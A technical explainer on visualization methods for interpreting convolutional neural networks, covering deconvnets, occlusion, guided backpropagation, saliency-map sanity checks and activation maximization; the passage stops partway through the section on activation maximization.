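# Visualization tools for interpreting convolutional neural networks

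## Convolutional networks and the parts that can be shown

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes in an image, or sometimes a sentence, and outputs a decision such as "leopard". It does this through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. A training procedure finds the settings for that arithmetic from labelled examples. A large network has millions of these settings, so a person who opens the file sees only a very long list of numbers. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, complained that many computer vision researchers used these networks as black boxes, with only a vague idea of why they worked.

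Since 2013, researchers have built visualization tools that turn the numbers inside a CNN into pictures of what a part of the network responds to, diagrams of which parts feed into which others, and tables that compare how different inputs activate the same parts. The conclusions people can draw from a display depend on which numbers went into it, so it helps to know first what the network computes.

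### From pixels to a decision

The basic operation is the convolution. A filter (also called a kernel) is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. Here is a 3 by 3 patch of a grey image, where larger numbers mean brighter pixels, next to a 3 by 3 filter:

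```
   patch            filter
 1   2   8        -1   0   1
 0   1   9        -1   0   1
 1   1   7        -1   0   1
```

Adding the right-hand column of the patch and subtracting the left-hand column gives (8 + 9 + 7) − (1 + 0 + 1) = 22. Adding the bias of −5 gives 17. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), then replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, so 17 stays 17.

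If the patch is mirrored so that the bright side is on the left, the sum is −22, the bias lowers it to −27, and ReLU turns it into 0. An evenly grey patch gives a sum of 0, which the bias lowers to −5 and ReLU turns back into 0. So this filter responds to a vertical edge only when the bright side is on the right.

The network slides the same filter across the whole image and records the result at each position. The grid of results is a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A 3 by 3 filter fits in nine positions on a 5 by 5 image, so its feature map is 3 by 3. Hadji and Wildes count this reuse of one filter at all positions, together with the restriction to small neighbourhoods, among the main reasons CNNs suit images. Reusing the filter also greatly reduces the number of weights, since the 3 by 3 filter in this example has nine weights and a bias regardless of the image's size.

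A convolutional layer has many filters side by side, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. From here on, a "unit" means one such channel. A filter in the second layer works on all the feature maps of the first layer at once, with a separate weight for every position in every map. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, write the whole step as

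activation = F(Σ w·a + b),

where a stands for the incoming activations, w for the weights, b for the bias and F for the ReLU.

Pooling layers, placed between some convolutional layers, shrink the feature maps. Max pooling with a 2 by 2 window keeps only the largest of each block of four activations. A block containing 17, 0, 4 and 9 becomes 17 regardless of where in the block the 17 is, so the network loses a little information about position and tolerates small shifts in the image. Pooling also increases the area of the image that each unit in later layers depends on. Even without pooling, this area grows with every layer. For example, a unit in the second of two 3 by 3 convolutional layers depends on a 5 by 5 area of pixels. Early layers tend to pick out edges, while later ones respond to more complex things. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of car headlights.

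The last few layers are usually fully connected: each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer before, with no sliding. (Such a neuron also counts as a unit.) The final layer has one neuron per class, and its outputs are raw scores, or logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P_i = e^(a_i) / Σ_n e^(a_n).

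Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises from 0 to 3, the first class's probability drops from 0.67 to 0.24 even though its own score is unchanged. A tool that explains one class's probability may therefore be explaining a change in another class's score.

Training starts from random weights. For each batch of labelled examples, an algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the error with respect to every weight, meaning how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Many visualization tools also use gradients, to measure how a unit or an output depends on pixels.

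### The networks and datasets that recur

MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits in ten classes. ImageNet contains over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories, though most experiments use the subset from its annual competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. AlexNet, the CNN described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), won that competition. Inception-V1, a CNN from Google researchers also called GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes in parallel within each block. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer "residual" network, in which shortcuts add each block's input to its output.

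AlexNet illustrates how much there is to display in a convolutional network. It has five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). The AlexNet entry that won the 2012 competition averaged several networks. Its five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network had an error of 18.2%. The convolutional layers hold 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, or 1,376 units in all. Each of the 96 units in the first layer has a 55-by-55 feature map, so that layer alone produces 290,400 activations for a single image. Any tool therefore has to select, average or group the activations it displays.

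Many leading vision models now use transformers, which split an image into patches and commonly outperform CNNs when training data is plentiful, according to *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025). Researchers still use and study convolutional networks. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) distilled a 7-billion-parameter vision model into smaller convolutional and transformer models, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests both kinds on ultrasound images.

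### Why only the first layer's filters are pictures

The weights themselves are the simplest thing to display, and this works well in the first layer. AlexNet's first-layer filters cover 11 by 11 positions, with one weight each for red, green and blue at every position. After some rescaling, a screen can draw each position's three weights as a coloured dot, so a person can look at the filter as a small picture. The picture shows what the filter responds to most strongly, because among patches of equal overall strength, the one that looks like the filter gives the largest sum.

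Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 first-layer filters and found stripes and edges at various angles and spacings, along with coloured blobs. They had split the network across two graphics processors, and the filters on one were largely colourless while those on the other were largely coloured. They had not designed this specialization, but it appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, and could be seen just by looking at the trained weights.

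Second-layer filters cannot be displayed as colour images in the same way. Each filter covers 5 by 5 positions with 48 weights at each (48 because each processor handled half of the 96 incoming feature maps), but a screen has only three primary colours. The weights for a single feature map can be drawn as a 5 by 5 greyscale image, but this only shows how heavily the filter weighs one first-layer unit at each position. That means little to someone who does not already know what the unit responds to, and the problem gets worse in deeper layers.

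In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) use a factorization method to reduce the many incoming channels to three, which they display as red, green and blue. Applied to Inception-V1, the method reveals clear spatial patterns, and they recommend it as a quick check that the units are learning something. They acknowledge that it shows little about what the weights do in the larger model. To make the weights of deep layers interpretable, they therefore pair each incoming and outgoing unit with a feature visualization, an image made to show what the unit responds to.

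### What a tool can display

Tools differ in which numbers they draw, and each choice suits a different question.

| What the tool displays | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Weights | Which incoming activations raise this unit's sum, and which lower it? |
| Activations for one input | How strongly did each unit respond to this image, and where in the image? |
| Inputs that activate a unit | What sort of image makes this unit respond strongly? |
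| Connections between units | Which units feed this one, and with what weight? |
| Effect of changing an input | Would the output differ if this part of the image were different? |
| Effect of changing a unit | Would the output differ if this unit's activation were different? |

Researchers can also use activations to compare inputs. Krizhevsky and colleagues took the 4,096 activations of AlexNet's last hidden layer for a test photograph and found the training images with the most similar activations. These images mostly showed the same kind of object, even though they often differed greatly from the test photograph pixel by pixel. The dogs and elephants, for example, appeared in many poses. This is decent evidence that the layer holds information about the kind of object, but it doesn't show which of the 4,096 units carry that information.

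A tool can find inputs that activate a unit by searching a dataset for the images with the highest activations, or by building an image from scratch by adjusting pixels. Zeiler and Fergus instead traced a single activation on a real image back to the pixels that produced it.

Diagrams of connections range from drawings of the entire network, such as Harley's node-link diagram, to drawings of a handful of units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted links between them. These links are easy to read between adjacent layers but harder to read between layers further apart. In an example from Inception-V1 given by Voss and colleagues, some units respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, and a later boundary detector takes input from such units with the fine texture on either side. If one multiplies the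 weights through both layers and ignores the ReLU in between, the positive and negative influences of fine texture cancel. The diagram then shows no link, although fine texture excites or inhibits the boundary detector depending on the context.

### Active units and units that matter

The first four rows of the table concern what units respond to and how they connect. People who use these tools usually want to know why the network decided as it did, and for that the last two rows matter most. It is easy to slide from "this unit was very active" to "this unit is why the network answered cat". A toy case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the score for "cat" is a weighted sum of three units:

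| Unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the score | Score if the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | −5 |
| B | 5 | −1 | −5 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "cat" score is 6 − 5 + 0 = 1. A display of activations would rank C first, although C has no effect on the score, and B second, although B lowers it. A, the only unit that raises the score, would come last.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) argue from a study of ResNet-50 that real networks have the same problem. ReLU keeps activations from going below zero, so a map of activations doesn't show whether a unit supports or suppresses the output. A simple estimate of a unit's contribution is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which in the toy case gives exactly the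 fourth column. Melander and colleagues mostly used a more stable related method, Integrated Gradients, whose contributions add up to the output score. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many units that were active on an image contributed little to the output.

Ablation is a more direct test. Researchers set a unit's activation to a fixed value, usually zero, and run the network again to see what changes. If the output gets worse, the unit was causally important for it. For the ImageNet class "black widow", Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the salient channels that their contribution analysis had picked out. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes barely changed. Across classes, they needed to remove fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than by activation.

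What about units that look meaningful because they respond to one class and hardly to any other? Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit for class selectivity with the formula

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on one class and 1 elsewhere scores 0.8. They then ablated units and measured the damage to the network's overall performance. On MNIST, selectivity and damage had almost no correlation (0.095). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to hurt less. This looks bad for any tool that invites people to hunt for the "cat unit".

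Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They found cases where removing one unit caused a huge drop in accuracy for a single class. The two results are compatible because, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, other classes can gain accuracy when one loses it, which leaves the total about the same. They add that the class that suffers is not always the one the unit was selective for. Even for individual classes, the link between selectivity and importance is weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop for any class, with some highly selective units critical and many unimportant. A selective unit is therefore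 a reasonable candidate for a closer look, but researchers still have to ablate it to learn whether it matters.

Ablation can also miss a unit's contribution. If two units do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a test on photographs of Birman cats in which removing 70% of the channels in random order still left the class probability at 0.83. It fell to 0.61 when the channels most associated with one cat's tail were removed first. The result also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero.

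## Zeiler and Fergus: projecting feature maps back to pixels

Beyond the first layer, a unit's weights can't be viewed directly as an image, but each of its activations on a real image still comes from particular pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced activations back to those pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which is roughly the trained CNN run in reverse, from a feature map to an image. Zeiler and others had proposed deconvnets two years earlier to learn features without labels, but here the deconvnet reuses the CNN's weights and is not trained.

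Researchers could already build an image from scratch to excite a unit, a method called activation maximization. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this method needs a careful choice of starting image and doesn't show how much an input can vary while still exciting the unit. They therefore took several activations of the same unit, each from a different photograph, and projected each one back to pixels to produce a picture.

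### From one activation to a picture

The procedure has six steps.

1. Run a photograph through the CNN. At every max pooling layer, record which position in each window held the largest activation. These records are the "switches".
2. Pick one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
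4. Rectify: apply ReLU. The CNN's own feature maps are never negative, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed ones to have the same property.
5. Filter: apply the CNN's filters in transposed form. Where the CNN multiplied a patch by a filter and added up the products, the deconvnet multiplies the filter by the incoming value and draws the result onto the patch.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the signal reaches the pixels.

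Take the pooling block from the previous section, with activations 17, 0, 4 and 9, and suppose that a signal of 6 arrives from the layer above:

```
 activations     signal from above     after unpooling
  17   0                6                  6   0
   4   9                                   0   0
```

The switch points to the top left, so the 6 goes there. Rectifying leaves it at 6. If the feature map belongs to the vertical-edge filter from the previous section, the last step draws six times that filter onto the image:

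```
 -6   0   6
 -6   0   6
 -6   0   6
```

The patch is dark on the left and bright on the right, which is the pattern the filter responds to. Where neighbouring patches overlap, their values add up.

If the 17 had been in the bottom right of the block, the pooled activation would have been the same, but the deconvnet would have drawn the edge one position lower and further right. The layout of a projection therefore comes partly from the photograph, through the switches. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that, as a result, a projection looks like a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation.

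### Nine projections for each unit

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet, which took about 12 days on one graphics processor. For a random subset of units in layers 2 to 5, they found each unit's nine highest activations across the validation images, projected each activation separately back to pixels, and printed the projections next to the image patches they came from.

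Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 units responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 units were more specific to classes, responding to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. In layer 5 the projections showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a range of poses.

The most interesting case is a layer 5 unit whose nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections all picked out the grass in the background and left out the objects in front of it. Someone looking only at the patches would probably have searched for a shared object and found none. Projections add something to exemplars here, provided that one can trust them to show what excited the unit. (Whether people can predict a unit's activations from such pictures is a separate question, which later experiments took up.)

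Zeiler and Fergus also made projections during training, at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 to develop. They concluded that a network should train until it has fully converged. Tracking validation error leads to much the same conclusion and takes less computation, but it doesn't show which layers are still changing.

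### Redesigning the first layers of AlexNet

The paper's most cited practical result is a redesign of AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus visualized AlexNet's first two layers and saw two problems. The first-layer filters were a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling fine detail too coarsely. They blamed the aliasing on the first layer's stride of 4, which means the filter moves 4 pixels between positions.

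They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2, which gives about four times as many positions. The new projections were cleaner, and the error went down:

| Single network | Top-1 validation error | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Replication of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned network with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

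(Top-5 error is the five-guess measure from the 2012 competition.)

The visualization clearly gave Zeiler and Fergus the idea for the two changes, and the changes worked, but it may not have been necessary. First-layer filters can be read directly as small colour pictures, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had already shown, so the deconvnet was only needed for the second layer. An ordinary search over filter sizes and strides might have found the same settings, and Zeiler and Fergus didn't compare their approach with such a search. The gap of 1.6 points also doesn't isolate the effect of the two changes. Their network had full connections in layers 3 to 5, whereas AlexNet had sparse ones because it was split across two processors. The last row of the table shows a further gain of half a point from adding filters, but they didn't attribute that change to anything they had seen in a projection.

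I therefore think the redesign is a good example of using a visualization to form a hypothesis and the error rate to test it.

### Covering parts of the image

A projection starts from a unit, so it can't show whether the unit matters to the network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus studied the answer directly with a second technique, occlusion sensitivity. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network again, and recorded the probability of the correct class. They repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole image to map how much the answer depends on each region.

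For each position of the square, they also recorded the total activation of the layer 5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. This allows a comparison between what activates that map and what the classifier relies on. They printed three examples.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest unit responded to the dog's face, and covering the face with a gray square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

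The third photograph contains several objects, including a dog and some human faces. The projection of the strongest layer 5 unit showed faces, and the unit's activation fell when the square covered them, so the projection correctly showed what the unit detected. But the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. Someone who looked only at the strongest unit and its projection would have concluded that the network was classifying the image by the people in it. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier's use of many feature maps. The strongest of 256 units may have little weight in the class score, like unit C in the toy table of the previous section.

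In two of the three examples, the most active unit pointed to a region other than the one the answer most depended on. Three photographs are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that the strongest projection doesn't always reveal the reason for a decision.

Zeiler and Fergus drew a more favourable conclusion from the same experiment. The unit's activation dropped when they covered the region shown in its projection, and they took this to validate the other projections in the paper too. Three feature maps are little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the grass unit was not among them. The test is a good one, though, and would be easy to apply to that unit by covering the grass and checking whether the activation falls.

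Occlusion also has weaknesses. A grey square adds edges that were not in the photograph, so the square itself may cause some of the change in the network's response. If two regions carry the same evidence, covering only one may change nothing, as with ablating redundant units.

Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network treats the same part of different dogs alike. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part in each, such as the left eye. For each photograph, they subtracted the layer's activations after masking from those before and kept only the signs of the differences. Then they counted how many signs disagreed between each pair of dogs. The count is zero if masking the left eye raises and lowers the same units in every dog. As a baseline, they masked random parts.

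| Masked part | Score in layer 5 | Score in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye changed the activations more consistently across dogs than masking a random part, even though the training data had no labels for eyes. The result for the nose is less clear, given the spread in the measurements. In layer 7 the difference almost disappears, which Zeiler and Fergus suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. The test used only five dogs, so it is suggestive evidence that layer 5 holds some information about parts.

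### The deconvnet as an altered gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) compared the deconvnet layer by layer with backpropagation of a gradient from the activation to the pixels, and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. At a convolutional layer, both apply the same flipped filters. At a max pooling layer, both send the signal only to the position that held the maximum, which the deconvnet locates using its switches.

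Their own method used the unaltered gradient. To make a saliency map, they computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass, then gave each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. In the 2013 ImageNet competition, they used these maps to locate objects with an error of 46.4%, although the network had learned only from image labels. The winning entry, which was trained to locate objects, had an error of 29.9%.

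Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a third rule for the ReLU and called it guided backpropagation. Suppose two units had values of 2 and −1 going into the ReLU on the forward pass, and the signals coming back to them from above are −3 and 4:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the forward pass | 2 | −1 |
| Signal from above | −3 | 4 |
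| Gradient passes on | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 |

The gradient signal passed back through each unit depends on the unit's forward value. The first unit was active, so its signal passes through, and the minus sign means that the unit was reducing the target activation. The second unit was inactive, so a small change to its input would have no effect, and the gradient blocks its signal.

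The deconvnet uses only the sign of the backward signal to decide which values to pass on. It discards the −3, and with it the information that the first unit was suppressing the target. It also passes on the 4, although the second unit was inactive on this image. Guided backpropagation requires both the unit's activation and the backward signal to be positive, so nothing gets through in this example. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) also describes the three methods as different choices about which values to mask on the way back.

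Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation because they had built CNNs without pooling layers, which left the deconvnet with no switches. In the first three layers, this let them draw a unit's pattern without using a photograph. In higher layers, the deconvnet no longer produced sharp, recognizable structure. They attribute this to higher units responding to many different images, so that no single pattern can represent a unit and a reasonable picture has to draw on a particular input. Guided backpropagation worked without switches because it uses the record of which units were active instead. It also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a network trained with max pooling.

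They judged the methods by how sharp and recognizable the pictures were. This is a natural standard for a visualization, but a picture could be sharp just because it copies the photograph.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, show how easy it is to read explanations into such pictures. They projected all the activations of a layer at once, and compared AlexNet with VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN from Oxford. AlexNet's last convolutional layer retained more of the background, which they took as a reason for its lower accuracy. In one photograph labelled "mousetrap", the projection from VGG-16's last layer kept the head of a mouse. They concluded that the network used the mouse as evidence for the trap, since the two often appear together. This is plausible, and covering the mouse would have tested it. Without such a test, we know only that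 the mouse's head appeared in the projection.

### Projections that recover the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) observed that when they began the backward pass from different class scores of the same network, the gradient map changed a lot, but the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation hardly changed. They attribute this to both methods partly reconstructing the input image.

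The argument is easiest to follow with guided backpropagation and a single convolutional layer of random filters. On each patch, the method draws a sum of filters with positive weights, and it includes only the filters that responded positively to that patch. Take a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters:

| Filter | Response to (1, 0) | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | yes |
| (1, −2) | 1 | yes |
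| (−1, 3) | −1 | no |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | no |

With equal weights, the two included filters add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. Neither filter looks much like the patch, but every included filter matches it slightly, and the rest of their content cancels out. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough random filters the picture approaches the input image, whichever class score one starts from. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, on the order of a thousand filters is enough for an error below 0.1. Small filters are important. In a fully connected network on shrunken images, even 70,000 hidden neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters in a CNN.

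The deconvnet ignores which units were active, so it would add all four filters and get (0, 0). With real random filters it produces noise. Max pooling changes this, because the largest value in a window is usually a positive response. The switches therefore let through mostly the filters that responded, and the deconvnet starts to behave like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues confirmed this on random networks, where adding a max pooling layer turned the deconvnet's output from noise into a recognizable image of a cat.

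A random network has learned nothing, so a recognizable picture from one can't show what it learned. Nie and colleagues also tested a trained VGG-16 by making tiny changes to a photograph of a panda until the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed far more than the deconvnet or guided backpropagation maps did.

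Training did make a difference, however. With random weights, both methods reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, but with trained weights some patches were missing. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional layers, whose trained filters don't respond to patches without certain patterns, such as edges. On this account, a projection from a trained network shows which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but not which class those parts support. This weakens the mousetrap story in particular.

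This result may not fully apply to the original use of the deconvnet, because Zeiler and Fergus projected single units in convolutional layers, while Nie and colleagues mostly started from class scores. Their argument is also less rigorous for trained networks than for random ones. It assumes that all neurons in the first fully connected layer give nearly the same picture, and they support this by plotting the weights of two randomly chosen neurons. So they haven't shown that a grass unit and a dog unit in layer 5 would have the same projection. I still think their result weakens the case for the grass unit, because part of what a projection shows would appear whatever the unit responds to.

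### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this worry. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a later relative of Inception-V1, with random ones, block by block from the output to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they regenerated the maps and measured how similar the new ones were to the originals.

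Gradient maps and GradCAM maps both changed, although the GradCAM maps stayed close to the originals by one similarity measure. GradCAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation maps showed almost no change, even as the network lost everything it had learned. The deconvnet itself was not tested, but guided backpropagation builds on it, and Nie and colleagues had found that the two behave alike in networks with max pooling.

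In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, which a person could easily have accepted as an explanation.

They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that produces strikingly similar pictures without using a network. For a network with one convolutional layer, they also showed why edges appear. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active. The same ReLUs are active throughout an evenly coloured region, so the gradient is constant there, but at an edge different ReLUs become active and the gradient changes. This happens whatever the filter's weights are.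 The map looks sensible because the edges in a photograph usually outline its objects.

Their test has become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the saliency maps of a new image classifier and counts the low similarity after randomization in the maps' favour. Passing is a fairly weak recommendation, though, because a map of pure noise would also pass if it depended on the weights.

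### Replies and newer backward passes

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes what failing a sanity check means. An ordinary photograph often has one main object, so a trained network and a random one may give similar maps because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore reports experiments on images with more than one object. One network learned to name a shape, and another a digit in the same image. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to use, and the maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It did as well as the plain gradient on these modified checks.

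I think these results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues, though they appear to conflict. The 2021 experiments compare different networks, and a network trained to name shapes may have convolutional layers that filter out digits. Nie and colleagues compared classes within one network, where the convolutional layers are the same for every class. If so, guided backpropagation can show what a network has learned to ignore, but it doesn't reliably show why the network chose one class over another. The 2021 paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct saliency map for an ordinary image.

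The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce relatively high-resolution heatmaps but fail the sensitivity axiom, which requires, roughly, that a feature that changes the output gets some of the credit. Plain gradients also fail this axiom.

Researchers are still altering the backward pass. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that ReLU causes trouble because it switches abruptly between passing a signal and blocking it, so a tiny change to the input can flip it. They make the switch gradual, but only on the backward pass. In one version, the share of the signal that a unit passes back is the probability that the unit would be active if a little random noise were added to its value. With forward values of 2 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the shares are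 about 0.98 and 0.16, so the backward signals −3 and 4 become about −2.93 and 0.63. Unlike the deconvnet, this rule keeps negative signals and passes only a small share of the signal through the inactive unit.

They compared four explanation methods with and without their change on 1,000 ImageNet images, using two CNNs and a transformer. Across five quality measures, the change improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened them in seven, while the other seven were inconclusive. For the two CNNs, it improved results in 33 of 40 comparisons. The gains were most consistent in how well a map predicts the effect of changing the input and how much of the map falls on the right object in a mosaic of several images.

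A sixth measure, which they left out of that count, is the similarity between the maps for two different classes. Lower is better, and their change often increased it. On ResNet-50, the version that follows the altered signal for several steps scored 0.212, compared with 0.002 for the same procedure with ordinary gradients. They suggest that the higher score may partly reflect visual features that classes share. That may be true, but Nie and colleagues criticized the deconvnet for this same insensitivity to class, and none of the six measures compares a trained network with a randomized one.

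## Synthetic images that maximize a unit's activation

A projection starts from a photograph, and part of what it shows comes from that photograph whatever the unit responds to. Activation maximization doesn't need one. A program starts from noise or a blank image, computes the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps. The result is a synthetic image. As a formula, the program looks for

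x* = argmax_x [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty (or regularizer) that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the problem. Most of the work since then has gone into R.

### What the penalty does to the picture

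Take an image of two pixels and a linear unit, a(x) = w·x. Without a penalty there is no best image, because doubling the brightness always doubles the activation. Let R(x) = ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values. The gradient of the objective is then w − 2λx, which is zero at

x = w/(2λ).

With filter weights w = (3, 4) and penalty coefficient λ = 0.5, the optimal image is (3, 4), which is the filter itself. Halving λ gives (6, 8), the same pattern at twice the contrast.

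Adding the squared difference between the two pixels to the penalty gives R(x) = x₁² + x₂² + (x₁ − x₂)². For the same unit, the best image becomes (3.33, 3.67). The total brightness is still 7, but the difference between the pixels shrinks from 1 to 1/3. For a unit with w = (1, −1), which detects only contrast, the best image shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.33, −0.33). A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise, but also the edges that many units detect. Because the image depends on the penalty as well as the unit, two images are comparable only if they were made with the same penalty.

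### From digits to ImageNet classes

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) instead considered only images with a fixed norm ‖x‖ = ρ. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. For the linear unit above with ρ = 5, this constraint also gives (3, 4).

Their networks were not convolutional and were trained without labels on MNIST digits or 12 by 12 patches of natural images. They ran the optimization from nine random starting images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. Some third-layer units trained on MNIST produced patterns that looked like pseudo-digits. They also fed each pattern back into the network and found that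 it mostly activated its own unit rather than the others.

When they moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting images no longer led to consistent results. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because the images were simpler. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, likewise warns that results on a later ImageNet network depend heavily on the starting image, which was one of Zeiler and Fergus's objections.

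Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet CNN, penalizing ‖x‖² and starting from a blank image. They maximized the raw score rather than the softmax probability, which also depends on the other classes' scores. Maximizing the probability gave less striking pictures, as they had expected. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report the same result in *Feature Visualization* but suggest another possible cause, that the softmax function makes the optimization harder. Simonyan and colleagues' class pictures were recognizable, though each mixed several aspects of the class's appearance.

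### Noise and the Deep Visualization Toolbox

With a weak penalty, the optimization mostly produces extreme pixel values, fine repeated patterns, and common motifs with no overall structure. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) calls these results "hacks". They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them.

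Yosinski and colleagues suggest that fine patterns dominate these images because of the network's first layer. In that layer, filters for coarse edges had an average activation of about 90, compared with 5.4 for fine-edge filters. For both to influence the second layer, the weights on the fine-edge filters probably have to be larger. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it favours fine detail. Olah and colleagues point to pooling and to convolutions with a stride above 1, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Neither group claims that its explanation is conclusive.

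Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r that cleans up the image after each step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

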